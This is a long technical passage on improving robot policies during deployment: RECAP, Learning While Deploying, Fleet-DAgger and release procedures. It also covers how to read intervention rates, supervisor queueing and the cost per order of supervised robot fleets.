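A policy can lose routine skills if the selection method favours attempts that had problems. In CEL, a chunk's priority drops from 0.5 to about 0.04 if 20 searches in a row fail to retrieve it, although new successes still enter at 0.5. Discarding the attempts with the fewest interventions removes smooth work even more directly. Developers can check for lost skills by running a fixed test of ordinary jobs before each release. Suppose a skill normally succeeds 98% of the time, and the developer rejects any update that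 fails at least 3 of 50 attempts. If an update lowered the success rate to 90%, this rule would reject it about 89% of the time. It would also reject about 8% of updates that kept the rate at 98%. If an update fails the test, the developer can give demonstrations and ordinary successes a larger fixed share of the training data and try again.

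## Updating the policy while the robots keep working

Most recordings of a working robot contain no human corrections for the policy to copy, but they do show a result, such as a shirt folded in 90 seconds or one still crumpled when time ran out. Reinforcement learning uses these results to estimate which actions are worth repeating, so the robot can learn from attempts in which nobody intervened, including failures. It can also make the robot faster, which corrections seldom do because people usually step in to prevent a mistake rather than to save a few seconds.

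It is hard to work out which action caused a result. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), a post about the company's training method, gives the example of a robot that can't insert a portafilter (the handle with the coffee basket) into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle earlier.

A value function is a network that predicts from the current state how well the attempt will go. The advantage of an action is how much better the expected outcome is after the action than the value function predicted before it. If many recorded attempts with crooked grasps failed, the prediction drops right after a crooked grasp, and training can discourage the grasp instead of the later insertion. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate is a similar prediction, but it determines when to call a person rather than what the policy learns.

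### How RECAP scores recorded actions

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe RECAP, Physical Intelligence's method for improving a VLA with its own experience. For each task, it works as follows:

1. The policy learns from demonstrations.
2. Robots run the policy. They make some attempts alone, and in others a supervisor takes over to correct mistakes. People label every attempt as a success or a failure.
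3. A value function trains on all the recordings for the task, old and new.
4. The value function rates each recorded action, and the action gets a positive or negative label.
5. The policy trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. At work, this input is always set to positive.
6. The new policy goes back to the robots, and the loop returns to step 2.

Every step costs one point, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. For an attempt heading for success, the value $V$ is therefore minus the expected number of remaining steps, apart from a rescaling. RECAP compares predictions 50 steps apart:

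$$A_t = V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t) - 50,$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. The robot takes 50 actions per second, so this covers one second of work. Suppose the value function expects 3,000 more steps until the espresso is ready. If it expects 2,900 one second later, the advantage is $-2{,}900 + 3{,}000 - 50 = 50$. If the portafilter slips and the estimate rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250.

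The cutoff for a positive label depends on the task. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the actions in the robot's attempts qualified. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was already reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% did.

An invented example shows what the label does. Suppose 80% of the recorded grasps in some state come from the left and 20% from the right, and a quarter of the left grasps and all of the right ones have a positive label. Among the positive grasps, the two sides are equally common. A policy with its input set to positive will therefore grasp from the right half the time instead of a fifth of the time. Developers can strengthen this effect with an exponent $\beta$:

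$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid \text{positive}, o)}{\pi(a \mid o)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The policy grasps from the right 50% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 80% of the time with $\beta = 2$. Amin and colleagues warn that high values of $\beta$ can make the robot's motions too aggressive, so they mostly adjust the cutoff instead.

RECAP always labels human corrections as positive, whatever the value function predicts. In *π\*0.6*, the conference version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) call this a deliberate choice and acknowledge that people don't always act optimally. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that corrections sometimes leave the robot further from success, so RECAP probably learns some bad actions this way.

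### What RECAP achieved

The table compares the final policy with the same model trained only on demonstrations for the task. All figures come from the company, and the data column gives attempts per round.

| Task and time limit | Robot data | Throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts, 200 s | 300 alone; two rounds | Up 50% | Over 90% after round one |
| Varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts, 500 s | 450 alone, 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90%; failures about halved |
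| Double espresso, 200 s | 414 alone, 429 with corrections; one round | More than doubled | Over 90%; failures about halved |
| Box assembly, 600 s | 600 alone, 360 with corrections; two rounds | Fell in round one, doubled in round two | About 90% for folding and for labelling |

The T-shirt result is the clearest evidence that outcomes alone can improve a policy, because the team used no corrections in those two rounds. RECAP also had much higher throughput on this task than two other reinforcement learning methods that used the same data.

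In a stricter test, the robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position in which the earlier policy often folded it face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because Amin and colleagues attribute it to learning without any interventions, while the appendix of their 2025 version lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment.

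The starting success rate for espresso is also unclear. The paper reports that failures fell by about half, which implies a starting rate of at least 80% if the final rate was over 90%. Physical Intelligence writes in its post that the success rate more than doubled, which would require a starting rate below 50%. Both sources report that throughput more than doubled.

Amin and colleagues also report running the espresso robot for 13 hours straight, but the company's post gives the hours as 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., which would be 18. The run is evidence that the system can keep going for most of a day. Neither account gives the number of drinks, failures or interventions, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

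### Learning While Deploying: one policy on 16 robots

RECAP collects a batch of recordings and then retrains the policy. Learning While Deploying (LWD), a method from Wang and colleagues, instead updates one shared policy while the fleet works. In their experiment, four robots restocked grocery shelves, and three robots worked on each of four other tasks: making tea, making juice, making cocktails and packing shoes.

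LWD gives a reward of 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. It trains a network called a critic to predict the outcome of carrying out one second of motion, $a$, from state $s$. A second network, the value model, predicts the range of scores that the critic gives to the motions recorded in similar states. The critic then learns to match the target

$$y = r + 0.997\,V_\tau(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward during that second, $s'$ is the state at the end of it, and $V_\tau$ is a chosen quantile of the value model's range. When an attempt ends, only $r$ counts.

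Suppose the critic gives five motions recorded in states like $s'$ scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average is 0.52, but the 80% quantile is 0.8, so a motion that leads to $s'$ gets a target of about 0.8. The higher target is reasonable if the robot can learn to repeat the better motions. LWD uses a lower quantile where the predicted scores are widely spread, and at 60% the target would be only 0.4. Basing the target on scores for recorded motions helps keep the critic from learning from its guesses about motions that no robot has tried. Over many updates, a success at the end of a five-minute task raises the scores of the steps that led to it.

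The policy then has to use these scores. The critic can indicate how to change a finished motion to get a higher score, but the policy produces each motion by refining random noise over several steps, and training through that whole chain tends to be unstable. LWD uses a technique called adjoint matching, which converts the critic's signal into a separate training target for each refinement. The aim is a policy in which

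$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/2},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy trained on demonstrations and $Q$ is the critic's score. If two motions were equally likely and score 0.9 and 0.5, their probabilities become 55% and 45%. That is a small change for one second of motion, but a five-minute task contains about 300 such choices.

Supervisors' corrections go into the same memory as the robots' own actions, and the critic scores them by how the attempt turned out. This seems better than automatically labeling corrections as positive, as RECAP does, because a clumsy correction can receive a low score.

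### How much of the 95% comes from learning on the job

| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| LWD before deployment | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LWD after deployment | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The 95% average combines two measures. For the grocery tasks, it uses the share of attempts that succeeded. For the long tasks, human judges gave each step 1 point if it went well, half a point if it was imperfect or needed a second try, and none if it failed. A score of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean that 91% of the drinks were good. If a task had six steps and each independently earned a full point 91% of the time and no points otherwise, only $0.91^6$, or 57%, of attempts would get every step right.

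The deployment phase lasted four hours, or about 60 hours of robot time across the fleet. Before that, LWD trained on 652.5 hours of recordings, including 337 hours of demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by earlier policies and 188 hours in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. HG-DAgger used the demonstrations plus about 60 robot-hours of new data. RECAP used the demonstrations plus two rounds of about 60 robot-hours each. Wang and colleagues adapted both HG-DAgger and RECAP to their own robots.

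LWD's lead over these methods could therefore come partly from its larger stock of earlier recordings. Comparing LWD with its own starting point is more informative. Four hours of work raised its average score on the long tasks from 0.79 to 0.91. When the team replaced the value model's range of scores with a single number, the final score was only 0.78, which suggests that tracking rare good outcomes matters. LWD also completed long tasks about 24 seconds faster on average than the policy trained only on demonstrations.

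### Batch or continuous updates

Batch updates are slow mainly because of the training. Each round in Amin and colleagues' work needed an average of about 200 hours of processing on an H100, a powerful AI processor, with a range of 20 to 520 hours. With eight H100s, an average round would take about 25 hours. In an eight-hour test of LWD's system, a recording typically took 41 seconds to become available for training, and a new policy typically took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

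*SOP* (2026), which describes the AGIBOT system that LWD builds on, gives the most direct comparison because it tests the same learning methods with continuous and batch updates. It reports that HG-DAgger and RECAP consistently did better with continuous updates, often with at least twice the success rate. It also claims that robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without their performance declining. These results come from the system's developer.

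Evidence from a single robot is encouraging but not conclusive. In *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on five tasks while the robot kept working. Overall success rose from 52% to 88% within one to two hours, and the policy kept its performance on tasks it already did well. However, the robot also kept working while training with the competing methods, so the new method's lead over them can't be attributed to training during work.

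Continuous updates make it harder to trace a fault. LWD sends out a new policy every 50 training steps. If 50 steps took 100 seconds (an assumed figure), the fleet would receive 144 versions in four hours. In the eight-hour test, 16 robots made 1,604 attempts, or about 200 an hour. At that rate, the fleet would make about six attempts with each version before the next one replaced it. Even a 300-attempt test of one fixed version would occupy the whole fleet for 90 minutes.

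Every recording should identify the policy version that produced it, especially since the shared data in *Learning from Fleet Experience* can come from several versions. LWD's system already numbers each snapshot of the training data, which helps developers reconstruct what a policy learned from. But they can't tell from those numbers which of 144 policies first learned a bad behavior.

A fault also spreads faster. In LWD's test, 99% of new policies reached a robot within 55 seconds, and the published algorithm has no test between training and release. If an update raised the failure rate from 2% to 20%, a fleet making 200 attempts an hour would have about 40 failures an hour. If only two of the 16 robots had received the update, those two would have about five. The bad attempts would also enter the shared memory and could be used to train the next update.

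Both approaches have safeguards against gradual drift. RECAP starts each round from the original pre-trained model instead of the previous round's policy. LWD keeps its policy close to a fixed reference, and the system in *SOP* gives every task an equal share of training. None of these safeguards guarantees that a particular update is safe to release. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model execution safety.

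For paid work, the sensible compromise is to train continuously but release updates in batches. A few robots in closed cells can use the newest policy and supply fresh data, while the robots handling customers' orders stay on a tested version. This slows learning somewhat because the policy in training learns less about the mistakes of the version at work, but a delay of a day or two is reasonable if it means knowing which policy is running.

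### A release procedure

Little published work tests how to release an updated robot policy. The following procedure combines results from the experiments with practices that software companies use for updates:

| Step | What the developer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze | Saves the policy, training data, failure detector and alarm thresholds under one version number | Engineering practice; LWD already numbers its data |
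| 2. Test | Runs ordinary jobs and known hazards in a closed cell, and times them | Published evidence that updates can damage skills; the test itself is practice |
| 3. Release to a few | Installs the update on two of 16 robots and has a person watch every attempt | Engineering practice |
| 4. Recalibrate | Resets the alarm thresholds using successful attempts by the new policy | Required by the mathematics of conformal calibration |
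| 5. Compare | Runs both versions on the same mix of jobs and counts interventions, failures and output | Standard statistics; the choice of measures is practice |
| 6. Extend or roll back | Adds robots in stages, or returns to the old version | Engineering practice |

The second step should measure speed as well as success. In RECAP's box-assembly task, the success rate rose in both rounds, but throughput fell in the first, so an update that produced fewer boxes per hour would have passed a test that measured only success. The known hazards should include every serious event from earlier versions, restaged with test goods.

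At the third step, the developer should assign jobs to the old and new versions at random. Otherwise, the new version may look better only because it received easier parcels. Running both versions at the same time also helps the developer find the cause of a problem. If both start to fail more often after a new lamp is installed, the update is probably not the cause.

The fourth step can't come earlier because it needs attempts by the new policy. Until it is complete, the old alarm thresholds have no guarantee, so a person has to watch every attempt on the first few robots.

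The comparison takes longer than many teams might expect. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 10% requires about 140 attempts with each version. Two robots making 25 attempts an hour between them would need less than six hours. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% requires about 1,140 attempts with each version, or nearly two days of round-the-clock work. A small trial can therefore catch a much worse update quickly, but a slightly worse one may reach the fleet before anyone can tell.

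The team should write down the conditions for a rollback before the release. Either one serious event or a failure rate clearly above the old version's should be enough to trigger it. The robot should first go to its fallback and then load the old policy between attempts. The systems in *SOP* and LWD also change policies only between attempts, which prevents a recording from mixing two versions. The team must restore the old detector and thresholds along with the old policy. The developer can keep recordings from the faulty version as examples of failure, but should exclude them from any training that copies the robot's actions.

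### What a fall in interventions means

After an update, developers often look first at how many interventions the robots need, as Weave Robotics did with its laundry robots. That number would fall if the policy improved, but also if the supervisor missed more mistakes or the threshold for calling a supervisor were raised.

The rate of failures despite help is again $f = p(1-d)$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that would fail without help and $d$ the share of those that a person repairs. If people step in only when necessary, the intervention rate is

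$$I = pd.$$

The two rates add up to $p$, so their sum shows whether the policy itself has changed. In this example, the intervention rate falls from 9% to 6% in three different ways:

| Situation | Interventions | Failures despite help | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Better policy | 6% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Less attentive supervisor | 6% | 4% | 10% |
| Threshold too high | 6% | 4% | 10% |

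The developer can't distinguish these cases by the intervention rate alone. If someone checks the finished orders, the failure count separates the better policy from the other two cases. Between those two, the threshold is the likelier cause if the supervisor still answers every help request promptly and catches the planted errors. If the policy and the detector have stayed the same, the developer can also apply the old threshold to the saved scores and count the requests it would have triggered.

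Several causes can act together, as when a better policy makes the supervisor less attentive. The sum is also misleading when people step in needlessly, because a higher threshold that removes only false alarms will reduce it even though the policy is no better. It therefore helps to change the policy and the threshold on different days where possible. When a new policy requires a new threshold, the developer should at least set it for the same false-alarm rate as before.

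In some systems, the threshold for requesting help changes by design. Sirius-Fleet's moving threshold accounts for part of any fall in its requests, and a smaller help budget reduces ThriftyDAgger's requests even if the policy doesn't change.

The most reliable check is to let both versions attempt the same jobs without help, in a closed cell with expendable goods. This measures $p$ directly, but it takes about 1,100 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in the table, from 10% to 6.7%.

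Larger improvements are much easier to confirm. Yang and colleagues plotted success and intervention rates side by side during training on four tasks. Their method improved success faster than the competing methods while needing fewer interventions. They then tested the policies separately, in 20 attempts per task, and total successes rose from 6 to 69 out of 80. A supervisor's inattention could explain a fall in interventions, but not such a large gain in successes.

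## How many robots one supervisor can serve, and what they produce

When robots need less help, the company saves money only if it uses the supervisor's spare time, usually by assigning each supervisor more robots. How many more depends on how often the robots call for help, how long each call takes and how long a stopped robot can wait.

### Output per robot and per supervisor

Suppose a task takes $t$ seconds and the robot needs help in a share $p$ of its tasks. Each time, it waits $W$ seconds for a supervisor, who then spends $H$ seconds helping. If every task succeeds with help, the robot completes

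$$\frac{3600}{t+p(W+H)}$$

tasks an hour and takes up a share

$$u=\frac{pH}{t+p(W+H)}$$

of one supervisor's time. For an invented packing robot with $t=20$, $W=15$ and $H=45$, this gives:

| Tasks that need help | Tasks per robot per hour | Supervisor time per robot | Robots per supervisor, at most 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 161 | 8% | 8 |
| 20% | 113 | 28% | 2 |

The better policy produces 43% more per robot but almost six times as much per supervisor, about 1,290 tasks an hour instead of 225.

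The 70% limit leaves room for busy periods. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) recommends planning for 60% to 70% utilisation before running a detailed simulation. The paper is about repair robots in orbit, but the same queueing mathematics applies to people who help robots.

Shorter calls help as much as rarer ones. If help took 10 seconds instead of 45, one person could serve 36 of the better robots instead of eight. Plus One Robotics, which supplies warehouse robots, seems to aim for short calls. According to Robotics 24/7, its robots call a remote "crew chief" when their confidence is too low, and the crew chief looks at what the robot sees and gives it an instruction. In an interview with Robotics & Automation News (2026), the company also recommends designing a robot from the start to run for at least an hour between interventions.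 With 45-second calls, one person could then serve more than 50 robots, but the hour is a supplier's design goal, not a measured result.

False alarms count towards $p$ too. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of tasks, and its detector catches 80% of the failures but also raises an alarm in 10% of the successful tasks. The robot then calls for help in about 11% of tasks, and one person can serve three robots. Without the false alarms, one person could serve 20. Supervisors can probably dismiss a false alarm faster than they can repair a failure, so the true difference would be smaller.

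All of this assumes that the robots call for help. If the supervisor has to notice the mistakes, attention sets a lower limit.

### Queues and simultaneous failures

The fixed 15-second wait is unrealistic, because robots wait longer when the supervisor has more of them to serve. If robots fail independently, with random gaps between calls and random call lengths, the average wait follows from a short calculation. Let $Z=t/p$ be the average working time between a robot's calls and $Q_N$ the average number of stopped robots in a fleet of $N$. Starting from $Q_0=0$,

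$$R_N = H(1+Q_{N-1}),\qquad X_N=\frac{N}{Z+R_N},\qquad Q_N = X_N R_N,$$

where $R_N$ is the average length of a stop, including the help, and $X_N$ is the number of calls per second. A robot that calls finds, on average, the queue that the other $N-1$ robots would have formed by themselves. For the packing robot, this gives:

| Tasks that need help | Robots | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Tasks per robot per hour | Tasks per hour, whole fleet |
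|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 32% | 13 s | 161 | 645 |
| 4% | 8 | 61% | 43 s | 153 | 1,225 |
| 4% | 12 | 84% | 100 s | 139 | 1,673 |
| 4% | 16 | 96% | 206 s | 120 | 1,918 |
| 20% | 2 | 57% | 14 s | 113 | 226 |
| 20% | 4 | 88% | 59 s | 88 | 352 |
| 20% | 8 | Almost 100% | 216 s | 50 | 399 |

With the better policy, going from 8 robots to 12 still adds 112 tasks an hour for each extra robot, so output alone would justify keeping the supervisor busy more than 70% of the time. The stronger arguments against doing so are that some goods can't be held in a gripper for 100 seconds, and that a supervisor who is busy 84% of the time has little spare time when the robots need more help than usual.

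If five supervisors share 40 robots instead of each serving eight, the average wait falls from 43 seconds to about 6, because a robot waits only when all five are busy. Larger pools also need proportionally less spare staff. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) cites a rule from Halfin and Whitt (1981), under which spare capacity grows with the square root of the workload. Forty robots need about 3.2 people's time on average, and adding $\sqrt{3.2}\approx 1.8$ gives five people. For 400 robots, $32+\sqrt{32}$ gives 38 people, instead of 50 at eight robots each. Those 38 would be busy about 85% of the time, which may be too much for a whole shift.

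A shared pool does not shorten the longest wait when all the robots fail together. If a new kind of bag jams all eight robots at once, the last one waits $7\times45=315$ seconds, and the last ones wait just as long if it jams all 40 robots in the shared pool. A network fault or a bad policy update can also stop all the robots at once.

A lasting change is worse. If a new product raises $p$ from 4% to 20% on all eight robots, output drops from 1,225 tasks an hour to 399. Four robots would complete 352, so the other four add only 47 tasks an hour, and the supervisor works without a pause. A company should therefore have a rule for pausing robots when the queue gets long and introduce new products at a few stations first.

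In a simulation reported in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026), the results reversed once the simulation scheduled the staff time needed to support the robots. Every robot fleet then delivered late more often than human transporters working alone. With two robots, the share of late deliveries rose by 0.37 percentage points under one dispatch rule, and robots waited almost two minutes for support on average. Demand for support rose from about 29 minutes a day with one robot to almost 100 with four, on the study's normalised scale.

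### Fleet-DAgger: which robot gets help first

When several robots need help and only one supervisor is free, a person or a program has to choose which robot gets help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a learning problem as well as a queueing problem, because the choice also determines which corrections the policy learns from.

They consider $N$ robots that share one policy and a much smaller number $M$ of supervisors. At every step, an allocation rule fills in a table with a row for each robot and a column for each person, putting a 1 where that person helps that robot and a 0 elsewhere. No row or column may contain more than one 1. A person can either teleoperate a robot or carry out a hard reset, which means physically restoring a robot that can't continue, such as one that has fallen over. Fleet-DAgger fills in the table as follows:

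1. It gives every robot a priority score.
2. People who have not yet spent a minimum time with their current robot stay with it. This prevents rapid switching.
3. People whose robot still has a high priority also stay.
4. Everyone else goes to the unassisted robots with the highest scores.
5. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

The policy then trains on all the teleoperated actions collected so far. Hoque and colleagues compare several ways of scoring the robots. Their own method, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty and risk), puts stopped robots first because they produce nothing until someone resets them. It puts robots whose ensemble of policies outputs different actions second, and robots that are likely to stop third. A network estimates that likelihood from recorded failures, such as falls and dropped objects.

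At the start of training, C.U.R. leaves stopped robots idle and sends people to teleoperate the others. A robot with a weak policy would soon fail again after a reset, so resetting it would take a supervisor's time without adding an example to learn from. One hundred simulated humanoids running a policy trained only on demonstrations fell 11,925 times in 10,000 steps and never succeeded. At five steps per reset, ten people would have spent about 60% of their time resetting them.

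The idle period lasted between 250 and 2,500 of the 10,000 steps, depending on the task. Such a wait is reasonable in a training hall but hard to justify when customers are waiting for orders. A robot may be left idle only if its fallback is safe for that long.

### Return on human effort

To compare the rules, Hoque and colleagues define return on human effort (ROHE). If $r_t$ is the fleet's total reward at step $t$ and $h_t$ the number of people helping at that step, then

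$$\text{ROHE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t}{1+\sum_{t=0}^{T} h_t}\right].$$

In the experiments, a completed task earned a reward of 1, and human time was counted in hundreds of steps. Suppose 100 robots complete 5,000 tasks while 10 people give 20,000 steps of help. The return is

$$\frac{10}{100}\times\frac{5000}{1+200}\approx 2.5.$$

The simulations used 100 robots and 10 supervisors, which were fully trained programs, not people. The three tasks were making a humanoid walk, making a four-legged robot walk and turning a cube in a robot hand. On all three, C.U.R. completed the task most often and had the highest return, up to 8.8 times that of a competing method.

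That figure is the best case, and the policies left at the end of training differ much less. Hoque and colleagues ran each policy for another 10,000 steps with people doing only resets:

| Priority during training | Humanoid: successes / resets | Four-legged robot: successes / resets | Hand: successes / resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0 / 11,925 | 33 / 1,134 | 70 / 523 |
| Random | 746 / 340 | 207 / 232 | 7,360 / 2,954 |
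| Uncertain robots, then stopped ones | 618 / 570 | 257 / 109 | 3,032 / 1,765 |
| Adapted ThriftyDAgger | Not tested | Not tested | 4,296 / 1,398 |
| C.U.R. | 771 / 289 | 257 / 64 | 6,033 / 2,344 |

With about the same amount of human time, choosing robots at random produced a humanoid policy almost as good as C.U.R.'s and a better policy for the hand. These results are averages of only three runs. They support using C.U.R. to keep a fleet working during training, but are weaker evidence that it collects the best data.

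The gains shrank as the number of supervisors for the 100 robots grew from 1 to 50. On the walking tasks, 25 and 50 supervisors achieved similar results, and 10 gave the highest return. A single supervisor could not reset the robots as fast as they failed.

The physical test was much smaller, with four robot arms at two sites pushing cubes to target positions. Two of the researchers teleoperated the arms over the internet or repositioned the cubes by hand. Each method had three trials of 250 steps per arm. C.U.R. again came first, but by a small margin. People often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a policy trained on their choices can be uncertain in states where it doesn't need help.

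Hoque and colleagues acknowledge assuming that supervisors are identical, always know what is going on, and switch between robots instantly. In ThriftyDAgger's burden formula, instant switching would mean setting the switching time $L$ to zero, which favours methods that switch often.

### What the measure hides

In the example above, suppose another rule halves the human time to 10,000 steps, but the robots complete only 4,000 tasks. The rule's return is about 4.0, so it looks better, although the company ships 1,000 fewer orders. The measure also doesn't count the time supervisors spend on duty but not helping. If the company employed 20 people instead of 10 and nothing else changed, the return would double because each person would be busy for half as long, but the wage bill would also double.

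The more serious omission is rare harm. The formula would treat a dropped bottle of acid like a dropped cube, as a few steps of reset time. Two allocation rules could have identical returns even if one caused a serious injury in 10,000 tasks and the other caused none. C.U.R. also gives no help to robots with a low estimated risk, so a hazard missing from the risk network's training data can go unattended while people help uncertain but harmless robots. Hoque and colleagues mention minimising failures as a possible objective for dangerous settings, but do not include it in the measure. A company that uses the measure should report injuries, near misses and damage separately, and reject any rule that increases them, whatever its return.

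Later work removes some of the assumptions. *IIFL* (2023) allows supervisors to act differently from one another. *Fleet Supervisor Allocation* (Akcin, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2025) addresses duplicated effort, since a supervisor doesn't need to correct all ten robots confused by the same object. Its allocation rule favours informative and varied data and allows for unreliable connections. In simulations with 100 robots, the rule achieved up to 3.37 times the return of existing methods, and the team also tested it with teleoperation over a 5G network. *Traversing Supervisor Problem* (Ji, Dong and Driggs-Campbell) studies a single supervisor who must decide which robots to assist. Hoque and colleagues describe this as a route-planning problem because the help is physical, which makes it closer to the job of someone clearing jams on a warehouse floor. All of these methods optimise output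 or learning, and none solves the problem of rare harm.

### What companies and laboratories report

In the post by Physical Intelligence, Ultra reports 96.4% autonomy over a full shift but doesn't define the figure, and the number of robots one supervisor can serve depends on the definition. If it means that a person was in control for 3.6% of the time, one supervisor at 70% utilisation could serve 19 robots. If it means that 3.6% of orders needed help, one supervisor could serve nine, based on the packing example above.

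The post also omits the number of orders in that shift, the share packed wrongly and the number of remote staff. It leaves unclear whether waiting counts as autonomous time and whether workers on site cleared jams. It covers only one shift, which the company chose to publish. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) attributes a rate of 165 items an hour to Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence. That rate is plausible, since Ultra's own chart runs from 125 to 175, but it still comes from the companies themselves.

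When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to its model's pretraining, interventions per laundry load halved and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. The post doesn't give the number of loads or the length of the interventions. The intervention rate also depends on the mix of garments, since the same policy would need more interventions for a load with more trousers or other items that require remote help.

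RoboHorizon also gives Weave's autonomy as 92% of total time. In an hour-long load, the other 8% would be 288 seconds. Weave's chart of interventions per load stops at 20, so interventions would have to average at least 14 seconds each, longer than the 5 to 10 seconds reported for its home robot. The robots and software versions may differ, or the 8% may include waiting. The number of interventions alone is not enough to plan staffing.

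Figure has shown longer runs in public. eWeek's *Figure AI’s Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages* describes a livestream in which the company's humanoids together handled about 1,300 packages an hour. Viewers could see the robots working, but the claim that no one was controlling them comes from the company. In a separate ten-hour contest in May 2026, an intern sorted more packages than a Figure robot, according to Live in the Future.

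Evidence from outside the companies that make the models is less favorable. In *PhAIL*, Arkhangelskiy (2026) tested four publicly available policies on a real arm, and the best took about seven times as long per operation as a person teleoperating the same equipment. That is still progress since 2015, when the best robot in a picking contest picked about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) gives a person's rate as about 400 an hour on a harder version of the task.

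In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the clearest report on staffing, two people supervised 12 robots doing laboratory chores. One stayed at a virtual-reality station and took over robots when needed. The other walked the floor, reset scenes and used a portable keyboard to call for takeovers. Splitting the work avoids constant switching between roles and makes good use of the teleoperator, who may need weeks or months of training.

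After one or two rounds of training, successful tasks per hour rose from 10 to 42 for putting a beaker in a refrigerator and from 66 to 112 for setting up a magnetic stirrer. These rates closely match the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts that fit into an hour. For the stirrer, a 90% success rate and 29 seconds per attempt give $0.90\times3600/29\approx112$. The rates therefore leave out resets and waiting, so the 12-robot floor would have produced less per robot. Zhai and colleagues don't compare their arrangement with other staffing levels, but six robots per person, with resets included, is still a more useful starting point for a company than an autonomy percentage. *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which studied 96 robots, doesn't report a ratio of robots to people.

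### When supervised robots cost less

Let $K$ be the hourly cost of a robot, including maintenance and software, $S$ its share of the supervisor's wage and $F$ the cost of on-site resets per robot-hour. If the robot attempts $X$ orders an hour, a share $f$ of them turn out badly and each bad order costs $c$, the cost per good order is

$$\frac{K+S+F}{X(1-f)}+\frac{f}{1-f}\,c.$$

The following comparison uses the queueing results above and invented prices. A robot costs $8 an hour, staff cost $25 an hour, and a bad order costs $10. Each call also takes 30 seconds of an on-site worker's time while the robot is stopped. A person packs 200 orders an hour by hand. A conventional packing machine can pack 600 orders an hour and costs $40 an hour, including its operator.

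| Method | Bad orders | Running cost per good order | Cost of bad orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person packing by hand | 0.5% | 12.6¢ | 5.0¢ | 17.6¢ |
| Two robots per supervisor, help in 20% of tasks | 1% | 22.5¢ | 10.1¢ | 32.6¢ |
| Eight robots per supervisor, help in 4% | 1% | 8.2¢ | 10.1¢ | 18.3¢ |
| Eight robots per supervisor, help in 4% | 0.5% | 8.1¢ | 5.0¢ | 13.2¢ |
| Conventional machine, 600 orders an hour | 0.3% | 6.7¢ | 3.0¢ | 9.7¢ |
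| Conventional machine, 150 orders an hour | 0.3% | 26.7¢ | 3.0¢ | 29.8¢ |

At a 20% help rate, a supervisor and two robots pack 226 orders an hour, hardly more than the 200 the supervisor could pack by hand, and the company also has to pay for the robots. Cheaper remote labour wouldn't be enough to change this. ABI Research's *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* mentions workers in the Philippines who teleoperated robots in a Japanese shop. If a remote supervisor cost $8 an hour instead of $25, packing an order would still cost 25 cents.

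At a 4% help rate, the robots cost less than the person only if fewer than about 0.9% of orders turn out badly. Supervision costs only 2 cents per order, so such a company would gain more by halving its bad orders than by doubling the number of robots per supervisor.

Speed matters as much as supervision. If each task took seven times as long, or 140 seconds, the robot would complete about 25 an hour, and the machine cost alone would be 32 cents per order. At that speed, the robot couldn't compete in this example even if it never needed help.

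The conventional machine is the better choice when there is enough uniform work. In the example, it becomes cheaper than the best robots at about 395 suitable orders an hour. Below that, or when products change often, the robots have the advantage, since a company can buy two or three of them and move them. Fortune (2026) reports that traditional control software often took weeks or months of on-site programming for a single task. But it also says that most general-purpose models perform well below human accuracy at first, so setting them up involves training and mistakes too.

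Home robots have a different cost structure. Weave's laundry robot sells for roughly $8,000 (Jungco, 2026, *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*), but every robot sold adds to the cost of remote help as long as it keeps getting stuck (Sacra, *Hidden Labor Costs at Weave Robotics*). If supervisors cost $25 an hour and were busy 70% of the time, ten 10-second corrections per load would cost about $1. At five loads a week, that is about $260 a year for each robot, which the company has to recover through the purchase price or a subscription.

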